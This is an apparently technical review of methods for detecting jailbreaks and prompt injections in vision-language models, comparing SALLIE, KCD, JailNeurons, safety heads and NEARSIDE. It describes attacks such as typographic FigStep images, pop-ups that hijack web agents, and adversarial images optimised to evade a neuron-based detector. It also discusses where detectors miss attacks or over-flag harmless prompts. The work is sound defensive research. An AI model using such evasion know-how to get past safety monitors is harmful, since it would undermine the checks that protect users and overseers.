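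Adding five to ten conversations to the training data greatly improved the results, and performance on the original test held up. This is useful for an operator who finds a new attack and wants to update the detector the same day. For KCD, the improvement probably comes from retraining the compression network, because with $k$ at 50, ten new examples can't supply the 50th neighbour. The network is trained to group inputs by dataset, so it may also have learned what SafeMTData conversations look like in general. Testing on equally long, gradually escalating conversations with harmless endings would show whether it did, but the paper doesn't include this control.

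## SALLIE, which lets nearest neighbours vote across layers

Representational Contrastive Scoring requires training a compression network, and its false-alarm rate varied a lot between training runs. SALLIE, which Azov and colleagues developed at Intuit, also compares a new input with stored attacks and stored harmless inputs, but it has no network to train. At each of several layers, it finds the stored inputs closest to the new one and calculates the share that are attacks. If the average share across the layers is high enough, it flags the input.

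How well this works on images depends on the model and on how the researchers tuned the detector. On Microsoft's Phi-3.5, with one setting, the detector caught every image attack in the test but flagged 11% of harmless images. With another, it caught 98% of the attacks and flagged no harmless images, even though the researchers had tuned less of the detector to that model.

### A vote at each layer

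To set up SALLIE, an operator runs a large set of labelled examples through the model and stores the last-token state of each one at every layer. For a new input $x$, the detector looks up the $k$ stored states at layer $l$ that have the highest cosine with the new state. The layer's score is the share of these neighbours that are malicious, and the final score $\bar{p}$ is the average over a range of layers $L$:

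$$p^{(l)}(x) = \frac{\text{malicious neighbours}}{k}, \qquad \bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{l \in L} p^{(l)}(x)$$

SALLIE flags the input if $\bar{p}$ reaches the threshold.

Suppose that $k$ is 3 and a state has only two numbers. At the first of three layers, a new attack has the state (3, 4), and the detector has five stored examples:

| Stored example | State | Cosine with (3, 4) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
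| FigStep image | (5, 12) | 0.97 | malicious |
| Question about a photo | (4, 3) | 0.96 | harmless |
| Web page with a fake pop-up | (12, 5) | 0.86 | malicious |
| Question about a chart | (0, 5) | 0.80 | harmless |
| Request for a recipe | (5, 0) | 0.60 | harmless |

Two of the three nearest examples are malicious, so this layer's score is 0.67. If all three neighbours are malicious at the second layer and only one is at the third, the three scores are 0.67, 1.00 and 0.33, which average 0.67. With a threshold of 0.60, SALLIE flags the attack, although the third layer's score alone would have been too low.

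Averaging across layers gives some protection against choosing a bad layer, but the vote ignores how far away the neighbours are. Every input has $k$ nearest neighbours, even one that resembles nothing in the stored set, so a new kind of attack may be scored using examples that are nothing like it.

The operator can use the raw states or first compress them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the states vary most. In validation tests, compression didn't reduce misses on average, while a larger $k$ did. Compression would save time, though. With raw states on Phi-3.5, the neighbour search took 1.7 seconds per image input, compared with 0.3 seconds for the model to process a prompt of 1,000 tokens. (Neither figure includes the image encoder.)

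Azov and colleagues also tried averaging the states of all tokens instead of using the last one. On Phi-3.5, this raised the share of harmless images flagged from 11% to 40%, but on Google's Gemma-3 it gave a slightly higher F1 for images than using the last token did.

### Prompt injections and the data

SALLIE is also meant to catch prompt injections, in which an attacker, often not the user, puts instructions into the model's input so that it does the attacker's task instead of the one it was given. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes pop-ups that make a web agent, a model that browses websites for someone, click on them instead of finishing its work. A jailbreak is usually a request for something harmful, but an instruction to click can look innocent, so a detector that recognises harmful subjects might miss it.

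The detector puts both kinds of attack into a single malicious class. Its training set has about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples, with text and images in one pool. The image part of the data looks like this:

| Images | Harmless | Jailbreaks | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14,222 | 6,000 | 2,022 |
| Validation | 1,000 | 3,063 | 1,000 |
| Test | 460 | 200 | 446 |

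All 200 visual jailbreaks in the test set use the typographic attack from *FigStep* (2023). The 6,000 in the training set come from JailBreakV-28K. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) made that collection's 8,000 image-based attacks with two methods, one of which is FigStep. Azov and colleagues don't say which 6,000 they took, so the training set may also contain FigStep attacks, with different requests.

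The test includes 306 injection images from VPI-Bench, in which pop-ups, emails or messages carry the attacker's instructions. Azov and colleagues made the other 140 injections by rendering text prompts from the Astra benchmark as images in eight colour schemes. They describe both sources as held out, but the training set contains all of WAInjectBench's malicious images, and 145 of those are screenshots made with the VPI attack. Astra is the more convincing test of a new attack, since its template doesn't appear in the training data.

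### A target of 0.1% and a result of 11%

Azov and colleagues chose separate thresholds for text and images, each missing the fewest attacks while flagging at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs. With 1,000 harmless validation images, 0.1% is a single image, so the image threshold depends on one or two unusually high scores.

That would be a weak basis even if nothing changed after validation, because one false alarm in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. In the fullest form of tuning, SALLIE also used the validation data to choose $k$, the compression and the layers, which favours settings that happen to suit those images.

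These are the image results on the test set after full tuning, in per cent:

| Model | FigStep jailbreaks caught | Astra injections caught | VPI-Bench injections caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3 | 76 | 0 | 99 | 0 |

Phi-3.5 caught all 646 attacks, but its false-alarm rate was about 100 times the target. It flagged 5% of the MM-Vet questions, 9% of those from HallusionBench, which tests models on visual illusions, and 37% of the 60 questions from LLaVA-Bench. The threshold allowed at most one false alarm on 1,000 validation images, but it did not keep false alarms that low on LLaVA-Bench, whose images came from a different source.

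Gemma-3, by contrast, flagged no harmless images but missed 29% of the attacks, including every Astra injection. SmolVLM2 missed every visual jailbreak and caught 182 of the 446 injections (41%). Azov and colleagues suggest that its lighter safety training may be the cause, but they note that it is also about half the size of the other two models.

The figures above come from the second version of the preprint, and Gemma-3's results in the first version are almost the reverse. In the first version, Gemma-3 missed 1% of the Astra injections, 29% of those from VPI-Bench and 6% of the FigStep images, and it flagged about 5% of harmless images. Familiarity therefore may not explain why, in the second version, it did best on the VPI attack from its training data and worst on Astra. The Phi-3.5 results are the same in both versions, so the test images probably didn't change and the settings for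 Gemma-3 did. Apparently, the choice between settings that both looked acceptable on validation data can determine whether this detector catches nearly all of an attack or none of it.

The test also contains no harmless web pages, which make up most of what a web agent reads. This could matter a great deal because the training set has 1,724 malicious screenshots and only 722 harmless ones. If a model groups web pages together regardless of whether they contain an injection, about 70% of a harmless page's neighbours would be malicious. That is enough to raise an alarm at the image threshold of 0.68 that Azov and colleagues use for Phi-3.5 in another setting.

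The text test has a better control than the image test because its harmless inputs are the counterparts of its injections. After full tuning, Phi-3.5 did worse on text than on images, missing 34% of the text attacks. The other two models did better on text. Gemma-3 missed 23% of the attacks and flagged 6% of harmless text, for an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.83 on images. SmolVLM2 scored 0.57 on text and 0.44 on images. So SALLIE isn't generally better at images, and the lack of a similar control in the image test may explain part of Phi-3.5's lead on images.

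### How much to tune for each model

Azov and colleagues compare three calibration regimes for setting up the detector. In the shared regime, every model uses the same $k$, compression, threshold and relative layer range, such as the middle half of the network, with separate settings for images and text. In the threshold-only regime, the operator resets the threshold for each model and keeps the other settings the same. In full calibration, the operator chooses all the settings separately for each model.

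Resetting the threshold made an enormous difference on images. It raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.99 on Phi-3.5 and from 0.68 to 0.98 on Gemma-4, a newer model from Google. Here are the threshold-only results:

| Model | Threshold | Attacks caught, of 646 | Harmless images flagged, of 460 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.68 | 630 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-4 | 0.61 | 623 | 3 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.90 | 352 | 0 | 0.71 |
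| SmolVLM2 | 0.92 | 147 | 1 | 0.37 |

The thresholds explain the improvement. Azov and colleagues searched for the shared settings using Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, and the threshold had to meet the 0.1% target on both. Phi-3.5 needed only 0.68, but Gemma-3 needed 0.90 because a few harmless validation images had mostly malicious neighbours in its hidden states. The shared threshold therefore had to be about 0.90, far too high for Phi-3.5.

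The published F1 shows how many attacks this cost. Phi-3.5 had no false alarms at 0.68, and raising the threshold can't create any. With TP for the number of attacks caught, that leaves

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{\text{TP} + 646} = 0.50 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{TP} \approx 215$$

The detector caught about a third of the attacks with the shared threshold and nearly all of them with its own. The attacks already scored higher than the harmless images, so only the threshold was wrong. For Gemma-4, the same calculation gives an increase from roughly 333 detected attacks to 623.

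Gemma-4 is better evidence than Phi-3.5 that the other settings transfer between models, because Azov and colleagues kept Gemma-4 out of the search. SALLIE did well on Phi-3.5, but they had used that model to choose the settings. They had also used Gemma-3, and SALLIE still missed 45% of the attacks on it, so a new threshold is not enough for every model.

More tuning isn't always better either. Full calibration raised the number of attacks caught on Gemma-3 from 352 to 457 without any false alarms. On Phi-3.5, it caught the last 16 attacks but added 49 false alarms. An operator would have had trouble predicting this. Full calibration picks the settings that miss the fewest validation attacks within the 0.1% limit, so the settings that did worse on the test presumably looked at least as good on the validation data.

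### What zero false alarms can show

A detector with no false alarms on 460 images doesn't necessarily have a false-alarm rate of zero. For error rates of zero, Azov and colleagues use 95% Clopper–Pearson bounds, which give the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. With no errors in $n$ inputs, the two-sided version of the bound solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.025$$

For 460 images, $p$ is 0.8%. The true rate could therefore be as high as one false alarm in 125 images, eight times the 0.1% target. Showing that the rate is below the target would take about 3,700 harmless images with no false alarms.

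Phi-3.5 missed none of the 200 FigStep images after full calibration, so by the same bound its true miss rate on such images could be up to 1.8%. Gemma-4 flagged 3 of 460 harmless images, which gives a 95% range of about 0.13% to 1.9% for its false-alarm rate, and even the lower end is slightly above the target.

These bounds account only for sampling error and assume that future images come from the same mixture of sources as the test images. The jump from 5% on MM-Vet to 37% on LLaVA-Bench suggests that a change of source can matter much more than sample size. A result of zero false alarms on MM-Vet, HallusionBench and LLaVA-Bench is therefore very weak evidence about false alarms on scanned letters or shopping sites.

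### The contrastive method under the same rule

Azov and colleagues also reran KCD, the nearest-neighbour version of Representational Contrastive Scoring, on the same hidden states and data. They followed the released code, trained its compression network on up to 1,500 examples from each source, and compared each input's distances to its 40th-nearest harmless example and its 40th-nearest malicious one. They used the same 0.1% rule to choose one layer and one threshold for each kind of input, and ran everything three times.

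The table compares the average KCD result with fully calibrated SALLIE on text and images together. Balanced accuracy gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight, whatever the proportion of jailbreaks among the inputs.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, SALLIE | Balanced accuracy, KCD | F1, SALLIE | F1, KCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.854 | 0.800 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
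| SmolVLM2 | 0.675 | 0.536 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

A detector that flagged every input would have an F1 of 0.75, because the test has 1,559 attacks and only 1,060 harmless inputs. On Phi-3.5, KCD has a higher F1 than SALLIE, but it flagged 32% of harmless text, compared with 0.5% for SALLIE.

The two methods perform about equally on images with Phi-3.5. Fully calibrated SALLIE had an F1 of 0.96 and flagged 11% of harmless images, close to KCD's 0.97 and 9%. The paper's abstract and introduction instead highlight the threshold-only result, an F1 of 0.99 with no false alarms, but picking SALLIE's best regime after seeing the test results gives it an advantage over KCD. The difference is clearer on Gemma-3, where KCD flagged an average of 34% of harmless images and SALLIE flagged none.

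KCD was also less stable. In three runs on Gemma-3 that differed only in the random seed for training, its F1 for text was 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32. SALLIE has no random training step, so the same data and settings always give the same result. This is a practical advantage for an operator who has to rebuild the detector whenever the model changes.

KCD's own threshold rule, from *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection*, maximizes a mix of balanced accuracy and F1. With that rule, KCD did far worse on harmless images, flagging 89% to 94% of them, depending on the model. Its false-alarm rates in the original tests were 10% to 25%, on other models and a mix of text and images. Azov and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, but they gave KCD more training data than its designers did, so a lack of examples probably doesn't explain the failure. More likely, the threshold again didn't carry over to new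 harmless inputs.

### Two commercial models as judges

An alternative to reading hidden states is to show the input to another model and ask whether it is an attack. Azov and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. They warned both models that text in the image might be part of the attack and, for injections, included the application's own instructions when available.

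Both judges did well on text, with F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.97. On images, GPT-4.1-Mini scored 0.85 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored 0.54. Their overall precision rounds to 1.00, so they raised almost no false alarms, and their image scores imply that they detected roughly 74% and 37% of attacks. Threshold-only SALLIE caught 98% using hidden states from Phi-3.5 but only 54% using those from Gemma-3, so it beats GPT-4.1-Mini with one model but not the other.

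The comparison also favours SALLIE because it had 8,022 malicious images to compare inputs with, some of them made with an attack that appears in the test, while the judges had only written instructions. Both judges are small, cheap models from 2025, and stronger ones would probably do better.

WAInjectBench's harmless images include ordinary web pages, so it can test whether a detector catches injections without flagging every web page. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each image was malicious. It caught 94% of the VPI screenshots, where the injection is visible, and flagged 0.3% of the harmless images. But it caught none of the 500 screenshots from WebInject, an attack that changes pixels too slightly for a person to notice. SALLIE's training set includes those 500 screenshots, but its test has no attacks of that kind, so it's unclear whether hidden states would reveal an injection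 that GPT-4o misses.

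## JailNeurons and other detectors that read neurons, attention heads or one direction

SALLIE and Representational Contrastive Scoring start from whole hidden states, which contain thousands of numbers per layer. Most of those numbers probably have little to do with safety, and a classifier trained on a few hundred examples can easily rely on irrelevant ones. Several groups have therefore looked for a small part of the activations that is enough to detect attacks.

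In *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that this works. With the same training data, selecting a few entries of the hidden states, called JailNeurons, barely changed the results on familiar inputs. But it reduced false alarms on plain-text prompts, which were new to the detector, from 44% to 2%. They ran this comparison on only one model and may have tuned the detector on the test data.

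### Finding the neurons

Gan and colleagues first trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the whole hidden states from each layer of four models. A linear SVM separates two groups with a flat boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. At nearly every layer, it separated the training attack from the training questions almost perfectly. But when they added other attacks and other harmless inputs, every layer had at least one dataset with accuracy below 80%.

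A neuron in their method is one entry in a layer's output, so a layer with 4,096-number states has 4,096 neurons. (An appendix calls them MLP neurons, but the formula acts on the output of the whole layer.) To find the important ones, Gan and colleagues take jailbreaks that succeeded and look for the smallest change that would make the model start with "Sorry". They train a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron, which weakens the layer's output $o$:

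$$h(o, m) = (1-m) \odot o$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Training minimises

$$\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - \log P(\text{“Sorry”} \mid x, m)$$

where $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask values and $\lambda$ is the price of masking. Suppose a layer's output is (2, 5, 1, 3) and the mask is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.6). The next layer then receives (0.2, 4.5, 1, 1.2). If this raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.1% to 25%, the second term falls from 6.9 to 1.4. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the mask costs only 0.16, so it is well worth it.

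JailNeurons are the neurons with mask values above a cut-off $\tau$. With $\tau$ at 0.4, the first and fourth neurons in the example qualify. JailNeurons make up less than 2% of the neurons in the models tested, or at most about 80 out of 4,096 per layer. The mask is only for finding these neurons, and the detector uses their original values.

Gan and colleagues tested whether these neurons matter by switching them off in one layer at a time on 500 successful JailBreakV attacks. The probability of "Sorry" rose from almost zero to about 0.20 on Janus-Pro and to between 0.25 and 0.46 on LLaVA-1.5. Switching off five times as many random neurons left the probability at 0.005 or less. Because the masks had been trained to raise this probability, the increase is weaker evidence than it appears.

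A better test is to find neurons with one attack and switch them off during a different attack. On LLaVA, switching off neurons found only with JailBreakV raised the probability of "Sorry" to between 0.18 and 0.30 on JAMLLM, an attack that optimises the image, so the neurons aren't specific to one dataset. However, Gan and colleagues don't report the effect of switching them off on harmless questions. If "Sorry" becomes just as likely on those questions, the neurons may control apologies in general rather than anything about jailbreaks.

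### Seven layers and one classifier

The detector takes JailNeurons from layers at regular intervals, starting with the first. On LLaVA it uses every fifth layer, or seven of the 32, which gives fewer than 600 numbers in total. A linear SVM classifies these numbers as one combined list. Gan and colleagues train it on 80% of one attack dataset and 80% of one harmless dataset, a few hundred examples altogether.

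Using regularly spaced layers generally worked better than using only the first layers, only the last ones, or only those around layer 20, which HiddenDetect's results favour. A small neural network did worse than the SVM on some new attacks.

### Old and new attacks

All the attacks in these tests had succeeded against the model, so any attack the detector missed would have worked. The table shows the percentage of attacks caught, with MM-Vet as the harmless training data. For LLaVA and Janus-Pro, the threshold allows at most 5% false alarms on MM-Vet.

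| Model | Training attacks | JailBreakV | FigStep | JAMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | JailBreakV | 99.7 | 100 | 94.2 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | JailBreakV | 99.6 | 100 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | JailBreakV | 99.7 | – | 100 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | JailBreakV | 100 | – | 94.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep | 73.2 | 100 | 52.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | FigStep | 83.8 | 100 | 77.6 |

(FigStep succeeded too rarely on Qwen2-VL and MiniGPT-4 to be worth testing.)

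The perfect FigStep results are weak evidence that the detector catches new attacks, because JailBreakV includes FigStep images. On LLaVA, 96% of the JailNeurons found with FigStep were also found with JailBreakV. JAMLLM is a better test of new attacks, and the detector does well on it when trained on attacks from JailBreakV.

When trained only on FigStep, the detector caught about half of the JAMLLM attacks on LLaVA. CIDER caught 77% and JailGuard 71%, even though Gan and colleagues claim that both versions of their detector beat these methods. Detecting a new attack well therefore seems to require training on a varied set of known ones.

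### The choice of harmless training data

False alarms depend even more on the training data. These are the percentages of harmless inputs flagged on LLaVA, with JailBreakV as the training attack:

| Harmless training data | MM-Vet | MM-Bench | Text prompts | ScreenSpots | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| MM-Bench | 16.8 | 0 | 34.6 | 34.3 | 21.2 |
| Text prompts | 28.5 | 21.0 | 0 | 19.8 | 27.2 |

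MM-Bench has multiple-choice questions about images, while ScreenSpots and AndroidControl have tasks for agents that operate computers and phones. The low rates on these agent tasks are encouraging because SALLIE's image test had no harmless web pages.

Only MM-Vet worked well as training data here. Gan and colleagues suggest that its open questions about images are closest to normal use, whereas the other two sets let the classifier rely on superficial cues such as the answer format. This explanation is plausible, but an operator could not have known in advance that training on MM-Vet would generalise this well. On MiniGPT-4, the classifier trained on MM-Bench raised false alarms on 86.5% of text prompts, and even the one trained on MM-Vet flagged 9.2% of MM-Bench.

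The rate of zero for MM-Vet comes from about 44 questions, the one-fifth of its 218 that were left out of training. By the bound Azov and colleagues used, the true rate could be as high as 8%. The MM-Bench test had 200 questions, so its zero is more informative.

Harmless text prompts that sound dangerous cause more false alarms. Trained on MM-Vet, the detector flagged 17% of XSTest's safe prompts on LLaVA and 39% of those from OR-Bench, another test of excessive refusal. Gan and colleagues point out that models such as GPT-4 refuse more than 90% of OR-Bench, but this is a weak defence because a detector's false alarms add to the model's own refusals. The detector also flagged some ordinary prompts, including a request to list key events of the Second World War.

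### Does selecting neurons help?

To answer this, Gan and colleagues trained six detectors on JailBreakV and MM-Vet. All six used LLaVA's hidden states from regularly spaced layers and differed in how they selected or compressed them. All six also caught at least 98% of JailBreakV and FigStep attacks and flagged at most 0.5% of MM-Vet, so the differences appear only on new data:

| Input to the SVM | JAMLLM caught, % | MM-Bench flagged, % | Text prompts flagged, % |
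|---|---|---|---|
| JailNeurons | 94.2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| All neurons | 87.4 | 7.5 | 44.2 |
| All neurons, L1 penalty | 73.4 | 5.2 | 24.6 |
| All neurons, L2 penalty | 81.2 | 0 | 21.8 |
| Principal components | 77.5 | 1.0 | 62.6 |
| Neurons chosen by SNIP | 89.6 | 8.6 | 57.7 |

The L1 and L2 penalties discourage large weights in the classifier. SNIP scores neurons from a single gradient computation and selects a subset, but it flags more than half of the text prompts. A detector's performance therefore depends on which neurons it keeps, not just how many.

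However, these false-alarm rates were measured at one threshold, and the whole-vector detector might need only a new one, as SALLIE did on Phi-3.5. AUROCs for the text prompts would show whether changing the threshold is enough.

The settings are another reason for caution. The values of $\tau$ and $\lambda$ that Gan and colleagues use for LLaVA are the ones that did best across all six test datasets, including the supposedly unseen ones, and they don't describe a separate validation set. On Janus-Pro, the choice of $\tau$ makes a large difference:

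| Cut-off $\tau$ | JAMLLM caught, % | Text prompts flagged, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.9 | 31.8 |
| 0.2 | 85.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 80.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.4 | 61.9 | 15.3 |
| 0.5 | 45.1 | 18.8 |
| 0.6 | 54.7 | 28.8 |

Gan and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.2 for this model and call the method robust to the choice, but the 0.4 they use for LLaVA would miss 38% of the JAMLLM attacks here. Changing the mask's target word from "sorry" to "unfortunately", with $\tau$ still at 0.2, also raised the false alarm rate on text prompts from 4.4% to 27.8%. So the advantage over whole vectors is probably real, but the 1.9% in the comparison may be optimistic.

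### Cost and an attack on the detector

Checking a FigStep input took 1.02 seconds on LLaVA and 0.26 seconds on Janus-Pro, while writing a full answer without a detector took 12.08 and 4.29 seconds. Gan and colleagues therefore describe their method as faster than no defence, but this is true only when it blocks the input, because a harmless input still needs a full answer. Setting up the detector requires gradients through the model, but one A800 GPU server was enough for the experiments.

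They also tried an attack that Liang and colleagues left to future work. The attacker optimises an image to get a harmful answer while keeping the JailNeuron values close to those for the original image. The detector still caught 90.3% of these attacks.

This test is better than none, but a stronger attack seems possible. Gan and colleagues picked the version that reduced the attacker's loss the most, which may not be the one that evades the detector most often. An attacker who knows the SVM could also lower its score directly instead of trying to preserve every JailNeuron value. Gan and colleagues don't report how many of the optimised images still produced a harmful answer.

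### Few neurons for text, many for pictures

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* searched for neurons that cause refusals, and its results give some reason to doubt that a small set of neurons can cover every kind of image attack. It replaced each candidate neuron's value with its average on safe inputs and measured whether the model became less likely to refuse. It ran the search up to three times per model because other neurons can take over when the first ones are switched off.

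For harmful text, it found 48 to 130 neurons per model. Switching them all off lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on inputs like those used in the search. The same procedure with harmful pictures and a neutral question found zero to nine neurons, and switching those off had no consistent effect.

This is compatible with the JailNeurons results, because Gan and colleagues train a mask over all the neurons in a layer together, which can find groups whose members have little effect alone. They also look for neurons that help attacks succeed, while this search looks for neurons that produce refusals.

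The type of picture probably matters as well. With the neutral question, the ten models refused 10% to 93% of harmful pictures, but 62% to 100% of pictures that showed the request in words. A typographic attack may therefore activate the same few neurons as typed text, while a harmful photograph may not. Gan and colleagues don't report separate results for attacks whose harm is visible only in a photograph.

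### Safety heads

Attention heads are larger units than neurons. Each transformer layer has several heads that collect information from earlier positions, and each head produces a short vector. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, each with a vector of 128 numbers. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2025) found that removing a single head from Llama-2-7b-chat, a text-only model, made it respond to 16 times as many harmful queries.

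In *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Zhao and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguish attacks from harmless inputs. They trained a separate linear classifier on each head's output at the last input position. With 10% of the data for training, the classifiers for more than half of the heads were over 80% accurate. To narrow the selection, they reduced the training data to as few as two examples. Only a small number of heads, the "safety heads", still exceeded 80%.

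The reasoning is that many boundaries can separate two examples, so the classifier will work on new inputs only if the difference between safe and unsafe dominates the head's output. Zheng and colleagues repeat the test 20 times with different examples to reduce the effect of chance. Choosing the heads takes more than two labelled examples, however, because they measure the classifiers' accuracy on a larger validation set.

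The final detector is another linear classifier, trained on the outputs of the best heads together. If it detects an attack, the method adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model to refuse. Otherwise, the added instruction tells the model to give a full answer because the input "has been verified as safe", even if the detector has missed an attack.

The table shows percentages without and with the defence:

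| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench attacks that succeed | 87.2 → 3.6 | 77.7 → 4.8 | 91.9 → 3.5 |
| Matching harmless requests answered | 94.9 → 90.0 | 93.4 → 91.6 | 97.1 → 96.5 |
| VLGuard attacks that succeed | 83.9 → 2.6 | 46.4 → 1.7 | 56.8 → 1.2 |
| VLGuard harmless requests answered | 97.9 → 98.9 | 99.1 → 99.3 | 97.9 → 97.8 |

These rates depend on a list of refusal phrases that includes "It's important to note", so a harmful answer with a disclaimer can count as a refusal.

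The harmless inputs are more closely matched to the attacks than in most of these studies. For MM-SafetyBench, both come from the same kind of process, in which GPT-4 writes a question and software turns it into a picture. A detector therefore shouldn't be able to identify the attacks from their format alone. But a classifier on LLaVA's image encoder, which doesn't receive the question, reached 93% to 94% accuracy, compared with 95% for the safety heads, so most of the task seems to be recognising unpleasant pictures.

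VLGuard is harder in this respect because it pairs the same image with both safe and unsafe questions. The image encoder did no better than guessing on this dataset, while the safety heads reached 98%.

The detector that Zheng and colleagues trained on MM-SafetyBench was 88.6% accurate on VLGuard, about ten points below one trained on VLGuard itself. They also varied the number of heads without changing the training data. Accuracy on MM-SafetyBench kept rising as they added heads, but accuracy on VLGuard peaked at 16 to 40 heads and then fell. As with JailNeurons, selection helps mainly on unfamiliar data.

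Zheng and colleagues don't report a comparison with the whole last-token state. The 32 selected heads produce 4,096 numbers, as many as one full hidden state in LLaVA, so the selected part isn't very small.

In the tests on adversarial images, a detector trained on such images reduced the success rate of attacks made with Qi and colleagues' method from 66.2% to 1.3%. Without further training, it also reduced the success rate of ImgJP, an attack from the same 2024 paper as Gan and colleagues' JAMLLM, from 65.1% to 7.3%. These results show some transfer from one way of optimising pixels to another, but Zheng and colleagues don't report what share of harmless requests the model answered in this test.

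A later method, *LVLM-FDA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ranks attention heads by "separation probability", a lower bound on how accurately a classifier would separate malicious from benign inputs on new data. This targets generalisation directly instead of assuming that heads which work with two examples will also work elsewhere. The paper reports better defence and at least 15% less inference time than existing methods.

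*One Head to Rule Them All* (2025) uses a single attention head with no extra training. It reports stopping more than 98% of unsafe inputs with fewer than 5% false alarms. It would be surprising if one head were enough across different datasets, because performance peaked at 16 to 40 heads in the tests by Zheng and colleagues.

### One direction for adversarial images

NEARSIDE, an earlier detector, scores an input by the position of its last-token state along a single direction. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, computed this direction from pairs of inputs with the same request, one with a clean picture and one with an adversarial version of it. The studies of how images shift activations lack this comparison. Like the safety direction taken from text, NEARSIDE's direction is an average difference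 between last-token states, here adversarial minus clean in the last layer.

The threshold is the average score of all the training inputs. Suppose the clean states are (1, 0) and (3, 2), and their adversarial versions are (4, 4) and (6, 6). Both differences are (3, 4), so the clean inputs score 0.6 and 3.4 and the adversarial ones score 5.6 and 8.4. The threshold is 4.5, which separates the clean inputs from the adversarial ones.

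Huang and colleagues trained on 500 pairs for each of two models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and tested on three sets of 500 pairs with different harmful texts. The false-alarm rates below follow from the published accuracy and detection rates:

| Source of harmful text | LLaVA: caught, % | LLaVA: false alarms, % | MiniGPT-4: caught, % | MiniGPT-4: false alarms, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 78.2 | 9.4 | 99.6 | 0.8 |
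| Derogatory sentences | 88.4 | 0.4 | 63.2 | 1.0 |
| Harm-Data | 43.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 0 |

The 43% on Harm-Data is low largely because the threshold was too high. Huang and colleagues found that a lower threshold would have raised it to 87.6%, but they found that threshold by looking at the test scores. Judging by the published F1, it would also flag about 7% of the clean inputs.

The false-alarm rates also leave out the most important harmless inputs, which are ordinary questions such as one about a holiday photo. The clean inputs use the same requests as the attacks, and Huang and colleagues kept only pairs where the model responded harmlessly to the clean picture and harmfully to the adversarial one. Since the states come from the last layer, the direction may partly measure whether the model is about to refuse or comply. If so, the detector could flag ordinary questions as adversarial because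 the model is about to answer them too.

The direction transferred only partly between models. The two models represent information differently, so Huang and colleagues used 5,000 harmless inputs to learn a linear map from one model's states to the other's. With this map, the detector caught 66% to 99% of attacks when it used LLaVA's direction on MiniGPT-4, and it flagged 5% to 20% of clean inputs. Using MiniGPT-4's direction on LLaVA, it caught 71% to 97% of attacks but flagged 22% to 58% of clean inputs. Without the map, accuracy ranged from 24% to 71%; guessing would give 50%.

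Huang and colleagues also varied how far the attacker could alter each pixel. In the training images, the limit was 32 out of 255 brightness levels. In tests of 100 attacks each on LLaVA, the detector caught 70% with a limit of 16, 89% with a limit of 64, and 98% with no limit. Subtler changes were harder to detect, but all these images came from the same optimisation method, so the experiment doesn't test the detector on a new kind of adversarial image.

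The accuracy tests also do not show whether one direction works better than the whole vector, because they compare NEARSIDE only with JailGuard. In a sense, NEARSIDE does use the whole vector. Its score is a weighted sum of every number in the state, like a linear SVM's, and only the method of choosing the weights differs. Training an SVM on the same 500 pairs would show whether the simple average handles new attacks better.

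## Text-trained detectors on image attacks

Labelled text prompts are easier to collect than image attacks, so a detector trained on text would be useful if it also worked on images. There is little evidence on whether it does. In the closest thing to a direct test, which used two old models, a classifier trained on text missed about 70% of the harmful inputs that included images.

"Text-based detector" can mean three different things. The first kind reads only the typed text. The second learns from text, then reads hidden states that the model computes from the image and text together. The third also trains on images and uses text only to choose its layers. Only the second kind can show whether training on text transfers to image inputs.

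### Detectors that never receive the image

Azov and colleagues compared SALLIE with two detectors designed for text. EEG-Defender averages the last-token states of known attacks and of harmless prompts at each layer, then checks which average a new prompt is closer to. PIShield, which targets prompt injections, fits a linear classifier to the last-token state at a single layer. Both ran on separate language models, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. When an input had an image, they received only the accompanying text.

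The results, in per cent:

| | EEG-Defender | PIShield |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep images missed | 0 | 0 |
| Image prompt injections missed | 9 | 30 |
| Harmless image inputs flagged | 53 | 100 |
| Text jailbreaks missed | 82 | 3 |
| Text prompt injections missed | 62 | 0 |
| Harmless text flagged | 77 | 100 |

Neither detector had a lower false-alarm rate on harmless text than on image inputs, so the false alarms on images don't show that the detectors failed to transfer from text. EEG-Defender was more likely to flag a harmless text prompt than a text attack.

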